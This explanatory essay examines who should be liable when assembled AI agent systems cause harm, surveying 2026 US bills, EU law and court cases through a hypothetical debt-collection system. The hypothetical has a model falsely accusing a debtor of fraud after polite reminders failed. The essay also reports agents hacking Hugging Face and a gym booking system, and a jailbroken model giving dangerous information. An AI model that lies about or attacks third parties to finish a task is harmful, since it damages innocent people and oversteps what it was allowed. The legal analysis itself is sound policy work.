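Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, has a narrower proposal. He testified on 30 September 2026 before a Senate subcommittee examining rogue AI agents. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing dealt partly with a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports that Ohm recommended strict liability for both developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident leads to death or serious physical injury.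 For other losses from an AI agent's cyberattack, he suggested giving consumers a right to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law.

Neither plan would do much for the debtor. It suffered no physical harm, and nobody hacked anything.

### Three proposals from 2026

Lawmakers and campaigners made three proposals in 2026 that would each make developers pay in different circumstances. Only the first could realistically cover the invoice system.

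Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. It is a discussion draft, which she published for comment before formally introducing a bill. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

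The debtor is a third party of this sort. It had no contract with the developer and would struggle to prove carelessness. Its claim would still depend on how "agent" and "harm" are defined. Trahan's announcement refers to harms caused by developers' own agents, but this developer sold a model, which the wholesaler's staff unknowingly turned into something like an agent. A definition covering only agents that a developer sells as such would exclude the invoice system, as would a definition of harm that left out purely financial loss.

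The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill, a template with a blank where a state would put its name. It declares the development, training and release of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, to be an abnormally dangerous activity, so a court would not have to apply the two-part test. The developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which the bill defines as any of the following:

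- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. The bill applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, though that figure is in brackets for each state to set. If several such developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the whole loss from any of them. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted autonomously, and a contract that made a customer cover the developer's liability would be void.

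The debtor's €500,000 loss is far below these thresholds. Roughly 2,000 losses of that size in a year would be needed to reach $1 billion, and even then lost business may not count as property damage. The bill also exempts businesses that "wrap" or "orchestrate" a model, which describes the wholesaler quite well. The exemption covers only liability under this bill, so the wholesaler could still face an ordinary negligence claim.

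By contrast, the AI Agent Accountability Act proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would amend the hacking law and impose criminal and civil liability only on parties at fault. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) gives the fullest account of its terms in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

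Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the standard as "reckless design" for AI firms and reckless deployment for users. Recklessness means ignoring a known risk, while a developer that merely "should have known" may only have been careless. It is also slightly unclear whether the bill has been introduced. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the senators as announcing the bill, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they had introduced it. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

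The invoice system found public information and sent a letter from an account it had permission to use. It did not break into anything, so the Hawley–Murphy bill would not apply. The bill might apply to an Australian case that Axios describes, even though the goal was more trivial than collecting an unpaid invoice. A man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else.

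### Mobley v. Workday

Claimants can also try to hold suppliers liable under existing laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. Workday sells software that companies use to screen job applicants. Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it and every employer had turned him down.

American employment discrimination law applies mainly to employers, and Mobley was not applying to work for Workday. In July 2024 the court still let his case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf, because they had delegated part of the traditional job of rejecting candidates to its software. Mobley did not have to show that Workday meant to discriminate, only that its tools put protected groups at an unjustified disadvantage. In May 2025, without deciding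 whether Workday had discriminated against anyone, the court gave preliminary approval for his age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join.

This route would be harder for the debtor. The discrimination statutes expressly cover an employer's agents, and Workday built its product for hiring. The model developer sold a general-purpose service and did not know that the wholesaler was using it to chase debts.

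### Useful activities and the defence of negligence

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks negligence liability could still push companies to take better precautions, as it has in computer security.

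Calo's prediction has support in legal doctrine. The older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists an activity's value to the community among the factors courts should weigh, although the newer two-part test leaves it out. Supporters of strict liability can answer that blasting is useful too, and that builders still do it and treat compensation for the neighbours as part of the cost. Calo is also predicting what judges will do, so his point has little force against the CLAIM Act, because a legislature can impose strict liability on any activity it likes.

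Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), goes further and defends negligence as the better rule, arguing that it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to people other than the developer. But he thinks courts should modify it, and two of his suggested changes fit the invoice system closely.

Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model's behavior closely resembles a serious wrong by a person. He would also add a "malfunction doctrine", which would let a jury hear a claim without further evidence of the developer's carelessness if the model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong. A false accusation of fraud, sent to a company's clients to force a payment, seems a good candidate for both. The debtor might therefore do better under his version of negligence than under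 any of the three proposals. The developer could still defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care, which the CLAIM Act would not allow.

### Whether liability discourages investigation

Ramakrishnan also thinks that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to avoid investigating new risks or to keep quiet about what they find. This is worrying because the public depends heavily on developers to discover those risks. An internal report showing that a model lies when polite methods fail would help protect other customers, but the debtor's lawyer would also seek it as evidence against the developer.

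This is a serious objection, but it applies to liability in general and may be weaker against strict liability. In a negligence case, a warning that the developer ignored can decide the outcome. Under strict liability the developer pays whether or not it knew, so it gains less by staying ignorant. Ignorance would still help it somewhat, because the same warning could help prove that the model caused the harm, or support punitive damages if the developer had done nothing about it. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to liability rules can fully solve the problem, and that government or neutral experts need the power to check, before anyone gets hurt, how developers investigate risks.

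### Unlawful use and open-weight models

The White House has taken both sides of this argument in 2026. Its National Policy Framework of 20 March advised against letting states make developers pay when third parties use a model to break the law. But in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build", as Stanciuc reports. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. Existing law mostly requires fault, so neither man's view amounts to support for the CLAIM Act.

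The March framework is a set of recommendations to Congress and does not itself change any law. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, points out that companies are not usually liable for what other people do with a legally marketed product, but that liability is harder to assign when the developer's design and the user's input together produce the output.

The invoice system is a borderline case. Nobody at the wholesaler decided to use the model unlawfully. But if a court attributed the letter to the wholesaler, as supporters of assembler liability want, sending it would look like a third party's unlawful use, and the developer could claim the shield. The argument that helps the debtor sue the wholesaler could therefore protect the developer, which has more money.

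Open-weight models present a different difficulty because the developer cannot withdraw a published model or see who is running it, and users can remove its safeguards. 葉 reports that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The Future of Life Institute argues that the developer should be liable because it chose to publish the model. Its model bill would hold the developer liable for five years after release, even for harm from altered versions, but only if the harm was catastrophic and "reasonably foreseeable". The bill's general rule of strict liability does not have this limit. A developer that keeps control of its model would therefore be liable for more harm than one that gives control away, which seems backwards if the aim is to discourage risky releases.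 Damages could also be hard to collect if the developer is abroad and has no assets that a local court can reach.

### A developer that did not choose the loop

For assembled systems, the developer has the more specific defence that it did not write the prompt, keep the notes, schedule the daily runs or allow the connector to email strangers. The same model had drafted harmless reminders for weeks while a person read each one.

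The comparison with explosives helps the developer. Strict liability for blasting falls on the company that sets off the charge, and American courts have been reluctant to extend it to manufacturers. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a chemical maker loaded a toxic liquid into a railway tank car, which leaked in a yard near Chicago. The appeals court refused to hold the maker strictly liable for the clean-up, reasoning that the relevant activity was transporting the chemical, not making it, and that ordinary care could have prevented the leak. A developer could argue much the same about the wholesaler's unread letters. The Institute's bill avoids this problem by declaring the training and release of a model to be the dangerous activity. But the bill leans heavily towards developer liability, because a developer that paid for a catastrophe could use it to recover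 a share from other developers but not from a reckless assembler.

Supporters of developer liability reply that developers can foresee loops. Developers train models to use tools and advertise them for building agents, and the web search that found the debtor's clients came with the model service. A company that sells a product for connecting to other products can expect some customers to connect it badly. This argument is convincing for loops in general but less so for a particular loop, since the developer could not know that the wholesaler had stopped reading the letters.

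The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, offers a compromise. According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), developers could face product liability claims, some of them strict, and a deployer could ask a court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and solvent. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, a deployer would lose this kind of protection if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The wholesaler did not intentionally misuse the model, but whether it modified the system depends on how a court defines the system. Its staff never altered the model's trained parameters, but they turned a program that drafted letters on request into one that pursued a debtor every morning.

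A court could also consider which part of the system's behaviour caused the harm. The model wrote the fraud accusation, which was false and harmful in itself, so there is a fair case for making the developer pay at least some of the loss. If the system had instead sent the debtor 400 polite reminders in one morning, the model's wording would have been acceptable, and the debtor's complaint would be about the schedule.

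## The view that all suppliers should answer together

The letter to the debtor's clients is harder to attribute to one part than 400 polite reminders would be, because it required the model's draft, the notes that ruled out milder drafts, the scheduler that prompted the model again every morning and the connector that could send messages to strangers. Supporters of joint and several liability conclude that the debtor should not have to identify which part was at fault. The debtor could claim the whole €500,000 from the wholesaler, the model developer or a tool supplier, and whoever paid would then recover shares from the others.

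The debtor is outside the arrangement and cannot see how it works. The suppliers have contracts with the wholesaler, keep records of their own services and can buy insurance. They can also agree in advance who will bear which losses, which the debtor never had a chance to do.

Courts have sometimes helped victims in this way. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters fired at a quail and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from, so the court held both hunters liable unless one could prove the pellet was not his. But both had carelessly fired in his direction, and the only doubt was whose shot hit him. In the invoice system, every supplier may have acted properly, and the parts may have been dangerous only in combination. Joint liability is much easier to defend in the hunters' case, and most of the legal rules supporters rely on were written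 for cases like it.

### Who pays a bankrupt party's share

Suppose a court put 60% of the responsibility on the wholesaler, 35% on the model developer and 5% on the connector's maker, and the wholesaler then went bankrupt with nothing left. If each party owed only its own share, the debtor would collect €200,000. Under joint and several liability, it could collect the full €500,000 from the developer, or even from the connector's maker.

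Some legal systems then spread the missing share among the solvent parties in proportion to their own. The developer would pay €437,500 and the connector's maker €62,500, which is two and a half times its original share. The rule protects the debtor by moving the risk of another party's bankruptcy onto companies that may have contributed very little.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

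The most important law of this kind is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that businesses place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished and twelve other states had drafts. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October, in time for the deadline. Austria had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Claimants in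 late countries may have to rely on older rules for a while.

The debtor would get nothing from the Directive anywhere. Under Article 5, only natural persons can claim, which excludes a company. Article 6 limits compensation to three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes
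- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes

In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union states that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. The lost €500,000 is a pure economic loss, and agents that handle money raise the same problem. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and that the Directive makes a business selling an agent under its own brand liable for injuries but not for lost money.

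The debtor could still sue under national fault-based law, but it would have to prove much more. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such cases easier to prove, then withdrew it in 2025. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps, including how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of suppliers. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parliament's centrist parties disagree about reviving such rules.

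### Is the invoice system a product?

The Directive would apply if the debtor were a sole trader who developed a medically recognised anxiety disorder because of the letter. The trader could then claim for treatment and for income lost through illness, though not for income lost because clients left.

Article 4(1) lists software as a product, and the recitals add that the method of supply makes no difference, so a model that customers rent over the internet counts as much as a program on a disk. The model, the notes service, the scheduler and the connector could therefore each be a product with its own manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

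The model developer might object that the harm came from a letter, and that information is not a product. It could cite *KRONE*, a 2021 case in which an Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's top court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The trader could answer that the claim concerns a program that composed and sent an accusation by itself, not bad advice in a text that someone chose to read. Courts have yet to decide whether that difference matters.

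It is less clear whether the assembled system is itself a product. Nobody sold it, so nobody placed it on the market. But under Article 4(10), a manufacturer includes a business that develops a product for its own use, and "putting into service" in Article 4(9) covers the first commercial use of a product that never went on sale. On that reading, the wholesaler unknowingly manufactured a debt-collection program and put it into service.

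The reading fits the words reasonably well, but the recitals give lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples, which people build on purpose. A court could just as easily treat the tools as four products that a customer happened to use together. The trader would then have to sue over a defect in one of them.

Article 8(2) provides another way to treat the wholesaler as a manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control and then puts it into service takes on a manufacturer's liability. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification counts as substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard.

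Connecting a model to a scheduler and live email clearly increases the hazard. But a developer that advertises its model for building agents has probably foreseen such connections. If so, the wholesaler has not substantially modified the model by making them. A thorough risk assessment by the developer would therefore make it harder to shift responsibility to the wholesaler.

### How connections can make a product defective

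A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including through interconnection. They must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Under the recitals, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

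This provision helps the trader's claim against the model developer. A model that writes good individual reminders could still be defective if it starts making false accusations after a month of failed attempts, because developers can expect customers to connect models to notes and schedulers. The provision does little for the claim against the scheduler's maker. The scheduler ran a job every morning, as anyone would expect, and it is hard to think of a safer design that would still work as a scheduler.

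Article 4(4) defines a component as any item, including a digital service, integrated into a product or connected to it. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the product's manufacturer if the component made the whole product defective and the manufacturer performed, authorised or consented to the connection.

Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit others. A model developer that publishes an interface is therefore not answerable for every scheduler that customers connect to it. The developer is still answerable for defects in the model, which is a product whether or not the assembled system is one.

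### What the trader must prove and who then pays

Ordinarily, a claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 eases this burden. A court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant withholds relevant evidence that the court ordered it to disclose. It must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or that the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Those rules might include some duties under the EU AI Act. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

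For AI systems, the most useful presumption is in Article 10(4). It applies when the claimant faces excessive difficulties because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the defendant has disclosed evidence. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals cite the inner workings of an AI system as an example, and the claimant need not explain those workings to show that the difficulties exist. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive because it generally forbids countries to go beyond its text.

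Article 12(1) then provides for joint and several liability. The trader could claim full compensation from any one of the liable companies, and Article 14 would let that company claim against the others. Under Article 13, the developer could not reduce what it owes the trader by pointing out that the wholesaler never read the letters. Article 15 also stops companies from using contracts to limit their liability to the injured person.

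Under Article 11(1)(f), a component's maker escapes liability if it proves that the whole product was defective because of that product's design or because of instructions from the product's manufacturer. If the connector had a minor fault but the real problem was the wholesaler's decision to let it write to anyone, the connector's maker could use this defence.

Article 12(2) gives small software makers further protection. If a larger manufacturer builds a small company's software into its product and agrees in advance not to recover losses from that company, the article upholds the agreement. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, by Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues at Covington (2025), reports that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, and that the German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows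 such agreements.

The Directive therefore supports the view less than Article 12 might suggest. Joint liability applies only to companies that are each already liable, and a component's maker is liable only if the component is defective. If all four parts are sound and only the way they are connected is dangerous, the only possible defendant is the manufacturer of the whole, which would be the wholesaler if a court accepts that the whole is a product. In that case, the Directive is closer to assembler liability than to shared liability.

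### A commercial and technological unit

In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission suggested a broader rule in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. It would apply when several parties cooperate, by contract or in a similar way, to provide different elements of a "commercial and technological unit". If the victim can show that at least one element caused the damage in a way that would create liability, but not which one, all the providers would be jointly and severally liable.

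The experts illustrated this with a burglar alarm. One company makes the alarm, another makes the smart-home hub, and a third runs the software platform that links them. The companies have detailed contracts about how their products work together and are marketed. A burglar breaks in and the system doesn't alert the police. The homeowner cannot tell which product failed, so the experts would let the homeowner sue all three companies.

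A court would decide whether products form a unit by looking at joint marketing, technical interdependence, and how specific or exclusive the combination is. This limit seems sensible because companies that profit from selling their products as a set can fairly share the risk that the set fails, and they can readily divide the loss through their contracts.

The experts' rule would almost certainly not cover the invoice system. Four suppliers sold general-purpose tools that work with hundreds of others, and each may not have known that the wholesaler was using the rest. The answer might change if the model developer listed the connector in its own directory and promoted the two together. Even then, the debtor would have to show that at least one element caused the damage in a way that creates liability. The rule solves the problem in the hunters' case, where nobody knows who caused the harm,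 but it does not solve the problem of sound parts that are harmful in combination.

### Component parts and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

American courts have a similar rule for component makers. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a component's seller is liable if the component is defective and the defect causes harm. The seller is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into a product's design, and that integration makes the product defective and causes harm. Otherwise, a company that makes sound general-purpose parts isn't responsible for what others build with them. The reasoning is that without this limit, a maker of screws or switches would have to become an expert in every customer's product.

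*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested this rule on a language model. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. She sued the app's owner and Google, where the app's founders had worked on similar models.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. She also accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true. Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether Google had done enough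 to be liable.

The ruling is of limited help to the debtor. Google allegedly worked closely with one known company on one known product. The invoice system's model developer did not work with the wholesaler in this way, and the scheduler's maker was even less involved. The debtor would have to argue that the model itself was defective, and American courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in product liability cases.

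### Two American bills

The AI LEAD Act, the 2025 US Senate bill that lets some deployers leave a case if the developer can pay, would remove that last obstacle. Its definition of "harm" includes financial and reputational injury, so the debtor's loss would count. But the debtor is a company, and the bill may not let it sue. The definition of a claimant includes corporations, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals.

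The bill would hold a deployer liable as a developer if the deployer substantially modified the system. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, use, function or design, and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. A use the developer intended does not qualify. The wholesaler's staff made each change deliberately, but a developer that sells models for building agents must have anticipated changes like these. As with the Directive, the wholesaler could cite the developer's advertising in its defence.

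The bill defines an AI system unusually broadly, as any tool that uses "algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)" to facilitate actions towards an objective set by a person or machine. A scheduler arguably fits, so its maker could count as an AI developer under the bill, although the debtor would still have to prove a defect or carelessness.

Under the bill, if the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This is a weaker form of shared liability than it first appears, because limiting each party to its own portion would leave the debtor to work out how much of the harm each one caused, which supporters of this view want to avoid.

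The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for US states, comes closer to what supporters want. It would classify the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. If a defective model caused harm, any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate (legally sufficient) cause could owe the full amount. Courts would then divide the loss based on how much each party contributed to the harm and to the defect, what it knew about the model's risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. The wholesaler would probably owe a large share because it was closest to the letter, though the developer knew more about the model.

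The developer would no longer count as the manufacturer if it could prove that someone else had substantially altered the model in an unforeseeable way. Writing prompts and ordinary configuration do not count as alterations, so the way the wholesaler connected the tools would probably not release the developer.

The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) summarizes the bill as placing liability only on developers of frontier models. That is misleading, because the bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or integrates such a model, which includes a small wholesaler. The scheduler's maker would not be liable under the bill, since it did not develop, distribute or deploy the model. The debtor might still recover nothing, because the bill does not define harm and existing state law on purely financial loss would probably apply.

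### Parts that a program picks while running

All these rules assume that somebody chose the parts. Srinivasan argues in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that this assumption is false for newer systems. One company's agent may pass a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third, without any person choosing that combination. The component-parts doctrine treats components as fixed in advance, so a court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer "assembled" a product whose parts it never specified.

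The Directive's consent rule has the same weakness. A developer that gives its agent a list of approved tools has arguably consented to each of them. If the agent instead finds a tool on the open web, the developer has perhaps only made the connection possible, which does not count as consent under the recitals.

Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose between joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible. The presumption seems the most practical for a victim, who may be able to identify only the company at the start of the chain. Joint liability helps less because the victim still has to know whom to sue. Srinivasan therefore also wants companies to log every handover between agents, though these records might not identify a faulty part.

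### The scheduler's maker

Critics of shared liability can argue that a company selling a cheap scheduling tool should not have to risk paying €500,000. The company cannot see what its customers' scheduled jobs do, and inspecting them would intrude on the customers' business. If it raised its prices to cover the risk, customers who schedule only harmless jobs, such as weekly backups, would pay for harm done by other customers' debt collectors. Sharing liability may also weaken each company's reason to take care.

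Supporters usually reply that the scheduler's maker would rarely pay in the end, because it could recover the money from those more responsible. But the money is hard to recover if those parties are bankrupt or abroad. A better reply is that no serious proposal would make the maker liable just for being involved. The Directive requires a defective part, the expert group required cooperation, and the component-parts doctrine requires a defect or substantial participation.

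These limits make the view fairer but much less distinctive. Supporters began by arguing that the victim should not have to examine the parts, but to protect the scheduler's maker, someone has to examine at least that part and find nothing wrong with it. The presumptions in Article 10 are a reasonable compromise because they move much of this work to the companies that hold the evidence.

### What the debtor would recover

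On the strongest version of this view, the debtor could collect the full €500,000 from either the wholesaler or the model developer. The wholesaler connected the parts and did not read the letters, and the developer supplied a model that generated a false accusation of fraud when honest reminders failed. The makers of the notes service, the scheduler and the connector would owe nothing unless their own products were defective or they had marketed them as part of a set.

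No law or bill described here clearly produces that result. The Directive excludes the loss, and the model bill probably does too. The AI LEAD Act would cover the loss, but it may not let a company sue, and it would limit each party's liability to its own share. To help this debtor, a legislature would have to let companies sue and combine the AI LEAD Act's definition of harm with the Directive's presumptions and full joint liability. It would also have to accept that many more businesses would sue over lost money.

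## The view that each link in the chain should have duties set in advance

Liability rules decide who pays after the debtor has lost €500,000. Some regulators and researchers would rather set each business's duties in advance, so that the letter never goes out. For example, the model developer would have to warn its customers about the model's known faults, and the wholesaler would have to put someone in charge of the system. A regulator could fine either of them for not doing so, even if nobody had been harmed.

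One argument for setting duties in advance is that lawsuits are slow and don't always clarify the law. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and two years later the court had still not decided whether the company's hiring software discriminated against anyone. Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies and Google ended in a settlement, so other developers learned little about what the law requires of them.

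Duties set in advance would also help with the many hands problem. Nobody in the wholesaler's office did anything that clearly counted as a fault. But if a rule had required a named person to read the outgoing letters, failing to appoint one would itself have been a fault, and the debtor could have relied on it in court. The Product Liability Directive already lets some claimants use a breach of mandatory safety rules in this way.

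### The accountability horizon

Supporters also argue that no business in the chain can see enough to manage the risk alone. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what a business can see its "accountability horizon". A business generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with in turn, but it may know nothing about the chain beyond that. Even a home thermostat can depend on a national weather service that takes readings from thermometers owned by people the householder has probably never heard of.

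Each party in the invoice system sees only part of it. The developer's servers receive a prompt each morning with notes about failed reminders, but the developer doesn't know that a connector will send the reply. The scheduler's maker can see only that a job runs at the same time every day. The connector's maker handles outgoing mail without knowing that a model wrote it. The wholesaler knows all four suppliers, but it cannot inspect the model's training or predict how the model will behave after a month of failed reminders.

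Cobbe and colleagues conclude that these limits make risk assessment very difficult. Assessing risk properly requires knowing both how the developer made the model and how the customer uses it, and often nobody knows both. Separate tests of the parts do not replace this knowledge, because the testers may have had different threats in mind and statistical guarantees may fail once someone combines the parts. The chain can also change between runs, since the output of one service may determine which service receives the data next.

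They suggest making more of the chain visible by tracking data as it moves between companies, and by having AI suppliers check their customers' identities and purposes, as banks do. They accept that customer checks would reveal only a step or two of the chain. A check on the wholesaler in the first week would have found, correctly at the time, a small business drafting polite letters.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, consider why a business may not know about the risks in a system it uses. A supplier may keep a known risk confidential for commercial reasons, or may not have noticed it. Some risks do not exist until somebody puts the parts together. Duties set in advance work best against confidentiality, because a rule can force a supplier to share what it knows, but they are less useful against a risk that nobody has found.

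Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility on the regulated business that uses the system, but also regulate developers and integrators according to what each contributes, knows and can prevent. Microsoft funded their research, although the proposal would add to the duties of companies that, like Microsoft, sell AI services.

### The EU AI Act, link by link

The EU AI Act is the most detailed attempt to set these duties in advance. It regulates a model separately from the systems that people build on it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent running on another company's model therefore creates obligations for the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer. One business can be both the system's provider and its deployer.

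Cobbe and colleagues criticised the Act while it was still a proposal. Under that version, a customer that put a model to a new use could have become responsible for how the developer had trained and tested it. The customer could not have met that duty, and the developer would have had none. Cobbe and colleagues expected some customers to claim compliance anyway. The final Act's chapter on general-purpose models deals with part of this problem.

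Article 53 in that chapter requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give businesses that plan to build on it enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The next link in the chain is the downstream provider. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definition, which is the provider of an AI system that integrates a model, whether its own or another company's.

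Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. The provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, test it, document it, build in logging and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep logs for at least six months. A deployer with reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and tell the provider.

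These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Business | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for businesses that build on it | 2 August 2025 for new models, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
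| Any provider or deployer of an AI system | Support its staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Provider, deployer or tool supplier of a high-risk system for a listed use, such as credit scoring | The high-risk duties that fit its role | 2 December 2027 |
| The same businesses, if the system is part of a regulated product such as a medical device | The high-risk duties that fit their roles | 2 August 2028 |

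According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed April and August 2025 deadlines for the standards. They have since published one, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

A high-risk system already in service when the duties start will generally be exempt until someone significantly changes its design. A system that grows through small additions could stay exempt for years if regulators don't treat a new connector as a significant change.

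### Three ways to become a provider

Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

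The change of purpose is the easiest to make by accident, because nobody has to alter any software. Suppose someone at the wholesaler began asking the model which sole traders should be allowed to buy on credit. The Act lists evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so three people in an accounts office could take on the duties of a software manufacturer by adding a question to a prompt.

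The original provider would then no longer count as that system's provider, but under Article 25(2), as amended by the Omnibus, it must still supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. If the developer knew that its model tended to make false accusations when polite methods failed, it would have to tell the wholesaler.

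But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough. The wholesaler would then be responsible for a model it could not inspect, much as Cobbe and colleagues feared.

Article 25(4) covers the other suppliers. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the one in Article 25(2), so the developer might still need an agreement as the model's supplier.

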